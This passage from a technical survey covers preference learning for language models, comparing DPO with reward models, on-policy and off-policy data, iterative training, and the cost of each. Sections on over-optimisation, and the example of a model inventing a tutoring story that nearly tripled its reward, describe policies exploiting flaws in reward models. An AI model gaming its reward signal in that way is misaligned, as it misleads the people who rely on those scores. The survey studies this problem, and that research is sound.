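*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for learning a reward model first. It constructs a case with $n$ comparisons in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. DPO's error is then at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model designed to use few features can achieve an error of about $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features, five relevant ones and 10,000 comparisons, these errors are 0.1 and 0.0035, ignoring constants.

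Shi and colleagues also show that sampling new responses doesn't always make DPO equivalent to reinforcement learning. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy available, given unlimited data. They construct a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO and both fall short of that policy. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, DPO can do better than reinforcement learning. If both have the same limitations, online DPO can beat both offline DPO and reinforcement learning.

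### Where the theories disagree

Shuffling the data separates the effect of coverage from that of training speed. In Kim and colleagues' setting, DPO fits its data exactly, so a learner could pool the pairs from every round, shuffle them and still benefit from their coverage. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on shuffled replay data did little better than training on the original dataset on most tasks. So coverage of the pooled data can't be the full explanation, and something about the course of training must matter, as Tajwar and colleagues argue.

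Keeping the policy close to the reference model can explain why HyPO improves on DPO. HyPO doesn't label its new samples or use a reward model, so its gains can't come from the difference between judging and writing responses.

The theories also differ on whether online training needs new information about preferences. Kim and colleagues' proof assumes true labels in every round. In summarisation, however, Swamy and colleagues found that online training helped even when the labels came from a reward model trained only on the old data, so new human judgements are not always necessary. But when the SFT model had written all the responses in the preference data and GPT-4o had labelled them, one round of online DPO from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Both runs then used responses from the same model, and the reward model's labels gave no advantage over GPT-4o's. Starting the online round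 from the offline DPO policy did improve results, which suggests that the reward model is most useful once the policy has moved away from the original responses.

Experiments directly support Tajwar and colleagues' condition about unlikely responses, but this support doesn't distinguish their theory from the coverage theory. A starting model that often writes the best responses also has good coverage of them, so both theories predict little benefit from fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues make a more distinctive prediction. They expect a larger online advantage on tasks that need long planning, such as those given to AI agents. They did not test this, and their experiments used only short summaries.

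## When is a fixed or mixed dataset the better choice?

A weak model can learn more from fixed data than from its own responses, at least at first. The most direct evidence comes from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, in which Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using on-policy and off-policy pairs in every order.

### Two rounds in every order

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model answered each UltraFeedback prompt twice. PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, so a change of labeller can't explain the results.

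The three models had received different amounts of training. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. The Zephyr model was a version of Mistral 7B with SFT only. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had no such training until the researchers gave it one pass of SFT. These were their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
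| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, however, Zephyr gained far more from its own responses. It reached 33.3% when trained on off-policy data and then on-policy data, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

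Phi-2 always did worse when trained on its own responses, but its scores are too low to support a firm conclusion. With 805 questions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points, so several of the differences could be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model seldom writes responses that the labeller would rate highly, so it needs varied examples to learn what the labeller rewards. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it has already learned roughly what the labeller rewards and benefits more from high-quality responses. On this account, Llama 3 began in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second after training on UltraFeedback.

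A third dataset for Zephyr was designed to separate these properties from authorship. Llama 3 wrote both responses in each pair, so the pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses were about as similar as two of Zephyr's own. They were also better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama 3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time, after correction for length.

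In the first round, training on the Llama-written pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to 13.5%, almost the same as training on its own responses and far below the 20.8% from UltraFeedback. The poor quality of Zephyr's own responses therefore doesn't fully explain why on-policy data helped it less than UltraFeedback in that round. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama-written pairs raised Zephyr's win rate to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback and 33.3% for one on its own responses.

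The first-round result is good evidence that variety helped. The second-round result is harder to interpret. One round uses all of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 training pairs, so a second off-policy round probably repeated pairs Zephyr had already been trained on, while the other two datasets were new. Some of the apparent benefit of quality may have come from using new data.

### A test for choosing the source

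Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in before training it. Their theory starts from an ideal source of responses,

$$\pi_G(y\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward implied by the preference model. Nobody can sample from this distribution, so the test asks whether the policy or the fixed dataset is closer to it. A source counts as close if it gives higher probability to the responses that the preference model prefers.

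A dataset with many authors has no probabilities that anyone can calculate. The researchers therefore assume that each source would give its own responses higher probability than the other's. The probability comparison described earlier supports this for the policies, whose own responses were the more probable ones 84% to 97% of the time. With this assumption, the test becomes a contest between the two sets of responses:

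1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts.
2. PairRM compares each of them with each of the dataset's two responses to that prompt, which makes four comparisons per prompt and 8,000 in all.
3. The share of comparisons that the policy's responses win is its boundary score.
4. If the score is above 0.5, the developer trains on the policy's own responses. If it is below 0.5, the developer uses the fixed dataset.

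The whole test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO over the dataset. Llama 3 scored between 0.62 and 0.69 at its three checkpoints, and Phi-2 between 0.23 and 0.25. Zephyr rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after training on UltraFeedback, while Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B stayed below 0.5 throughout. All of these scores correctly indicated which source worked better.

The test was wrong about Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. The score of 0.58 favoured more on-policy data, but that data added only 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback added 8.5. Sun and colleagues blame the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of the time in a separate comparison. That comparison was stricter because it used a different judge, corrected for length and set Zephyr's responses against UltraFeedback's chosen ones. A developer using only PairRM would have missed the problem.

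The test also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another loss function for training on preference pairs. Llama 3 scored 0.66 after an off-policy round, but an on-policy round then cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

A policy's score depends on the dataset and the preference model, so the same policy can be in different stages for different datasets. The score also measures only which responses the preference model prefers, not how varied they are, although according to the theory a weak model needs variety. The preference model would presumably have preferred Llama 3's responses to Zephyr's too, yet training Zephyr on them was no better than training it on its own responses.

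### Mixing the two sources

Developers can combine data from more than one source. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an influential mixture that the Allen Institute for AI built for its open 8B and 70B models. The developers followed UltraFeedback's procedure, with newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. In the pairs they called on-policy, one response came from their own SFT model and the other from an outside model.

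Only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the 8B model's final mixture, about 7%, carried that label. The developers still found that including the SFT model's responses raised average performance compared with using only outside models on the same prompts.

Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same UltraFeedback responses did not, even when the dataset grew from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. For prompts from older datasets, generating new responses and labels worked better than keeping the original responses and labels. The final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. The developers suggest that the gap was larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70B model.

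The Tülu experiments don't show how much on-policy data is best, or for which tasks. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, studied both questions with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu 3 8B SFT model. Their on-policy responses came from the starting model, and one Skywork reward model labelled all the pairs. They sorted AlpacaEval 2's questions by type and compared Llama's length-controlled win rates after training on each source:

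| Type of question | On-policy lead over off-policy (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | +5.7 |
| Creative writing | −2.9 |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 |

The on-policy advantage did not grow with answer length, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. But the benchmark's 805 questions fall into 16 categories, some with only a few questions, and the leads for open-ended tasks are small.

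They then trained on equal numbers of pairs from each source, keeping the total the same. This beat either source alone for both models:

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
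| Llama 3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points over the single sources, but this figure matches the Tülu rows alone, and the average gain for Llama was about 3.0 points. In all four comparisons, mixing also beat HyPO, which uses unlabelled samples to keep the policy close to the reference model.

An even split between on-policy and off-policy pairs worked best of the proportions Li and Khashabi tried. Pan and colleagues tested adding 10% to 20% on-policy pairs, and warn that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

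Variety may explain why mixing helps, but making the policy's own responses more varied didn't have the same effect. When Li and Khashabi prompted Llama to give a different answer each time, its win rate fell to 21.4% after training. Higher sampling temperatures didn't help either. The responses were more varied but had lower reward-model scores. Zhang and colleagues had succeeded with a similar prompt, but their aim was to teach values that a model rarely expressed, not to improve answers in general.

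### Giving more weight to familiar pairs

A developer can also make a fixed dataset more closely resemble on-policy data by weighting its pairs. Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair more weight if the current policy is likely to write both of its responses.

Imagine sampling pairs from the policy forever and keeping only those that happen to be in the dataset, where they already have labels. Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Instead of doing this, which would be hopelessly slow, the method multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response:

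$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The raw probability of a long response is far too small to use as a weight, so Zhou and colleagues average over its tokens. They also correct for how certain the policy is at each step:

$$w(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t}{s_t}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token in position $t$. The denominator, $s_t$, is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If there are three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $s_t$ is 0.38. A response that continues with the third token gets a factor of 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53, at that position.

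A typical response from the policy has a weight close to 1, whether the prompt allows one obvious answer or many. If both responses in a pair have a weight of 0.5, the pair has a quarter of the influence of a pair whose weights are both 1. Calculating the weights takes almost no extra compute because it uses probabilities that DPO already needs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the method with DPO on UltraFeedback and on a hybrid dataset. For the hybrid data, the SFT model wrote five responses to each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth, then GPT-4 Turbo scored them all. The length-controlled win rates are averages over five runs:

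| Model | Before training | DPO, UltraFeedback | Weighted, UltraFeedback | DPO, hybrid | Weighted, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Weighting helped in every case, but changing the data helped much more. The size of the gain from changing the data is suspect, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the hybrid responses, labelled all of them, and is both the judge and the baseline in AlpacaEval 2.

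Most of the benefit came from weighting by the rejected responses. Weighting pairs only by how likely the rejected response was worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by how likely the chosen response was usually did worse than ordinary DPO. This fits the idea that a model benefits most from learning to avoid mistakes it would make.

However, the weights are not a proper statistical correction. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that turning an average over one source's responses into an average over the policy's requires dividing by the probability that the source would have written each response. Weighted Preference Optimization omits this division, but still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments. Zhou and colleagues report that fixed data could still perform worse than on-policy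 and hybrid data, even with the weights.

### Borrowing a few words from a stronger model

Weighting can't add new responses to the dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, instead had a stronger model, Qwen2.5 72B, write the first few tokens of each response and the policy write the rest. They expected a good opening to lead to a better answer because, for Llama 3, the reward for a response's first 100 tokens correlated with the reward for the whole response (0.81).

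They measured quality with a reward model, ArmoRM, and closeness to the policy with the weight that Zhou and colleagues had introduced. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and paired the best with the worst. These are the results of ordinary DPO on Gemma 2 9B, which began with a length-controlled win rate of 47.9%:

| Source of the responses | Mean reward | Closeness to the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
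|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 2, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 2, continuing Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

A short opening gave most of the improvement in reward and kept the responses almost as close to what Gemma would write. The final win rate was highest with openings of two to ten tokens. Longer openings raised the reward only slightly more and moved the responses further from Gemma's own. The researchers partly offset this drift by sampling the continuation at a lower temperature.

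Training on the rewritten answers with Weighted Preference Optimization instead of DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 68.4% to 75.7%. This supports the view that those answers had been less effective under DPO because they were far from the policy's own outputs. But weighting doesn't reliably fix the problem. Llama 3 reached only 36.1% with weighting on a hybrid dataset, compared with 48.1% with ordinary DPO on its own responses.

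The gain from continuing an opening was smaller for Llama 3, which went from 48.1% to 50.6%. Part of the gain may also come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their method but took the on-policy settings from earlier work.

A higher reward did not always mean a better answer. When a prompt asked for an event in which "you" had helped someone, Gemma replied that, as a language model, it had no personal experiences. When it was given the opening "A few years ago", it invented a story about tutoring a child, and the reward nearly tripled.

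### What predicts which source wins?

The type of task is a useful guide for problems with checkable answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports results on mathematics consistent with Li and Khashabi's. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training was most stable and successful when the policy had written both responses, and adding off-policy responses made training worse. But task type can't explain why Llama 3 and Zephyr responded so differently to the same prompts.

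The strength of the starting model better explains which source works best. Sun and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all found that off-policy data was better for Mistral 7B after SFT and on-policy data was better for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three groups tested nearly the same two models. Li and Khashabi found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also a well-trained model, did about equally well with either source.

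The quality of responses alone is a poor predictor of how useful they are for training another model. Qwen2.5's responses earned higher rewards than Llama 3's or Gemma 2's own responses but were less useful for training those two models. *CroCo* likewise reports that a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from another model's responses, much less than from its own, and attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality. However, the other model had only 3 billion parameters, so its responses may also have been worse.

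Quality matters when choosing among fixed pairs. When Li and Khashabi filtered UltraFeedback by different criteria, keeping the pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than keeping those the policy was most likely to write. Mixing the best 40% with on-policy pairs improved results further.

The best predictor so far of which source will work better is how the policy's responses compare with the fixed ones. With DPO, the boundary score correctly predicted the better source at 14 of 15 checkpoints. If the policy's responses win, on-policy data is usually the better choice. If they lose, a lightly trained model will probably learn more from the fixed data, but a well-trained one may not, as happened with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on Qwen2.5's responses. For such a model, mixing the sources is safer than relying on the fixed data alone.

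As starting models improve, fixed data needs stronger generators to stay useful. The Allen Institute still used outside models for Olmo 3. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs combine a response from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. But *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when all the generators were strong, the chosen and rejected responses were too similar to be useful.

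## What happens when sampling and training are repeated?

The first round of sampling and training usually brings the largest gain. How quickly the gains shrink in later rounds depends on the labeller, the prompts and how varied the model's responses remain.

### The loop

Iterative DPO repeats the same steps in every round:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A person, judge, reward model or answer checker labels them.
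3. The developer forms pairs, often from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and drops ties.
4. DPO trains the model on the new pairs, or on all the pairs collected so far.
5. The developer either keeps the original reference model or replaces it with the newly trained one.
6. The new model writes the responses for the next round.

Semi-online DPO is the same loop with much shorter rounds.

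The choice in step 5 changes what the loop aims for. If the reference model never changes, every round has the same target, and new pairs only help the model to find it. Now suppose that the developer replaces the reference model each time, that the rewards stay the same, and that every round reaches its exact optimum. Then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

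Three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ therefore have the same target as one round at $\beta\approx0.033$. If one response's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, one round multiplies its relative probability by about 7, and three rounds multiply it by about 400. Replacing the reference model after each round loosens the KL penalty gradually.

The target can also move when the loop changes the sampler. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for a given set of preferences, sampling distribution and reference model. When the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, that optimum depends on how often each pair of responses is sampled.

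### Gains by round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both generator and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each response three scores out of 5. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

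The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at judging answers. Its rankings of held-out pairs matched people's rankings 78.7% of the time before DPO and 81.7% after two rounds. But its answers became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Accuracy also fell on some tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where it dropped from 57.5% to 53.1%.

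Later projects tried to improve the judge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Meta-Rewarding also has the model evaluate its own judgements, and trains it on both answers and judgements, because a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and becomes easier to exploit. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier methods worked poorly on mathematics.

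An answer checker avoids the need for a judge. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 70B Chat on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem. The latest model became the new reference. They also added a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the chosen response:

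$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response and $\alpha$ was 1.

Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over four rounds, but the last round added only half a point. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while running a second round gave 78.0%, so updating the model helped as well as having more data. Without the added term, one round of DPO reached only 61.8%, and the chosen solutions became less probable during training.

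*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that the extra term reduced performance in a similar loop and made the model's responses less varied. The paper suggests that the term helps when the starting model still fits its SFT data poorly.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no labeller. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took the chosen responses from the SFT dataset and sampled only the rejected ones from the current model. The method is designed for human-written answers, but the experiments used UltraChat, whose dialogues came from OpenAI models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's average score on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second.

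SPIN's gains shrink by design. If each round reaches its optimum, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers and $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\lambda=2$, each round halves the remaining difference between the policy's log-probabilities and the dataset's, up to a constant for each prompt. Training stops changing the policy once the two distributions match, so the dataset sets a ceiling. SPIN is in this respect closer to imitation than to learning from preferences.

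| Method | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Iterative reasoning, Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | Average of six benchmarks | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | – | 63.2 |

*RLHF Workflow* describes a complete recipe that uses a separate reward model. In each of three rounds, Llama 3 8B generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. The responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt formed a pair. The developers trained on all the pairs collected so far and kept the SFT model as the reference. They started each round from the latest checkpoint, which halved the training time compared with restarting from the SFT model, with no loss in performance.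 The final length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% for the SFT model.

### Why the gains fade or reverse

A labeller's bias affects the loop in every round. *RLHF Workflow* tested this by replacing its reward model with UltraRM-13B, which favoured long answers more strongly. The resulting model's answers were 14% longer, and its length-controlled win rate was 20.7%, below that of offline DPO. Keeping the original reward model but subtracting a small penalty for each character made answers 42% shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate to 38.1%. However, the score on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, fell from 29.1 to 22.1.

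The loop also makes the model's responses less varied. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference model. Putting this reward into the exact solution gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and renormalises them. A response that starts at 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if the model's most likely response is the best one, but the loop adds no new information about preferences, so a wrong response becomes just as dominant if it starts out most likely.

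When samples vary less, they yield fewer useful pairs. Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds, hoping to get enough incorrect solutions. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 51.2% on MATH when the training samples came from a mixture of models, compared with 49.5% when they all came from the current policy.

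Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured how the pairs changed during four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini scored the responses, and the average gap between chosen and rejected shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar. This matters because the DPO gradient contains the difference between two terms, one for each response, and under the paper's assumptions

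$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\le C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations and $C$ depends on the pair. If the representations become nearly identical while $C$ stays moderate, the pair has almost no effect on the model. Training had not reached that point in the experiment, since the length-controlled win rate still rose from 17.5% to 19.9% in the fourth round. A small gap also makes labels less reliable, so noise may explain part of the slowdown.

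Their remedy takes the two responses from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the initial SFT model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
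4. If the future model's best response scores higher than the chosen one, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the upgraded pairs.

Each round trains two models, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The length-controlled win rate was 27.9% with this method and 19.9% with ordinary self-rewarding. Using only the old rejected responses, without the future model, gave 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the improvement came from the old responses. The method's gain over ordinary self-rewarding was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and almost nothing for Llama 3.2 3B.

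This result complicates the case for on-policy data, because rejected responses from an outdated model worked better than fresh ones. Zhou and colleagues had found that most of their method's benefit came from weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to write the rejected response. One possible explanation is that fresh mistakes are more useful only when the labeller can still tell them apart from good answers. The self-rewarding model may have been too weak a judge to do this, and a stronger outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter AutoJ, improved both methods.

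### Training past the best point

Training for too long can make a model worse even without repeated rounds. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. When they optimised a policy against the proxy, the policy's gold score could eventually fall.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL penalty, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

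The curve that described the earlier reward-model experiments also fitted these win rates well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ have to come from experiments, so a developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the good fit is not strong evidence for this exact form.

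The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less prone to the problem than the 1-billion-parameter model, and IPO was less prone to it than DPO. Penalising length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the policies were exploiting something else as well as length.

These experiments used fixed data. Fresh pairs can correct some of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit, but not errors that the labeller repeats in every round. Replacing the reference model adds another risk, because the KL penalty then measures only the latest round's movement while the total distance from the SFT model keeps growing. *RLHF Workflow* reports a likely case of over-optimisation even with a fixed reference. The developers could raise the length-controlled win rate to 44.8%, but scores on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly, and they released the model with the lower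 win rate.

### Searching for responses the model rarely writes

If the best response is very unlikely under the starting model, repeated sampling may never find it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a case with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model with which online DPO can fail for

$$T\le\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

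rounds, each adding one pair. Failure here means that every policy up to that point falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective, which happens with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does. At $\beta=0.05$ the bound is 6 rounds, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. A small $\beta$ allows the best policy to be far from the reference model, but sampling gives the learner no reason to go there. Kim and colleagues' theorem has a similar limitation in its first batch.

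Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) adds one term to the loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After an annotator has labelled the pair, training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

The added term, called an exploration bonus, lowers the probability of responses that the reference model tends to write, leaving more for unfamiliar ones. In DPO's derivation, the implicit reward of $\tilde y$ is its reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach under those rewards. If several policies fit the labels about equally well, the bonus favours the one whose implied rewards make the highest value achievable. The next samples test whether those rewards are right, and if annotators dislike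 the new responses, the DPO loss lowers the probability of those responses again.

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy with a manageable number of comparisons, even if the starting model has poor coverage. The proof assumes that the model can represent an optimal policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the problem isn't too complex to explore. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other forms of iterative DPO with significantly less preference data.

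*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) uses a similar idea. It adds an optimism term when it fits the reward, so that training favours responses that might have high rewards. It then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. The method improved Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 and other benchmarks, with little extra computation.

These experiments support exploration less strongly than the theorems do. A chat model already writes reasonable answers to ordinary requests after SFT, so the experiments include few cases where passive sampling fails badly. The guarantee also depends on labels that reflect true preferences. An exploration bonus steers the policy towards unfamiliar text, where a learned reward model is least reliable, so in practice it could also lead the policy to the reward model's errors faster.

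### What the loop costs

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* attributes the high cost of iterative DPO to repeated generation and labelling. This is true with human annotators, but when a reward model labels the pairs, training can require more computation than generation and labelling together.

The evidence comes from DOTA, a method for choosing which prompts to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, compared it with several alternatives over three rounds of online DPO on Anthropic's dialogue prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with computation in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations:

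| Prompts used in each round | Computation | Benchmarks with fixed answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.8 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Generate pairs for all, train on the 30% that DOTA's score ranks highest | 10.8 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
| Random 30% | 5.8 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | 6.0 | 42.79 | 61.88 |

The first two rows differ only in how many pairs the model trained on. Skipping 70% of the training reduced compute by 9.0 units, so training on every pair must have used about 12.9 units, and generating and scoring the responses about 6.9. By the same calculation, training also accounts for around 60% of the total for two Qwen3 models. These figures count operations, not hours, and generating text usually uses the hardware less efficiently than training does.

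DOTA saves on both parts by choosing prompts before generating most of the responses. It gives each pair a score called preference perplexity:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The score is high when the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. It needs no extra computation, because sampling has already produced both probabilities.

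To predict which prompts will give high-scoring pairs, DOTA first generates pairs for 3% of the prompts. It uses these pairs to train an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts likely to yield similar pairs end up close together. It then groups the prompts into clusters (125 for the Anthropic data). During each round, it repeatedly picks a cluster, samples some of its prompts, and generates pairs for them. It picks clusters based on their average score so far, plus a bonus for those it has rarely picked. After training on the selected pairs, it replaces the reference model and starts the next round.

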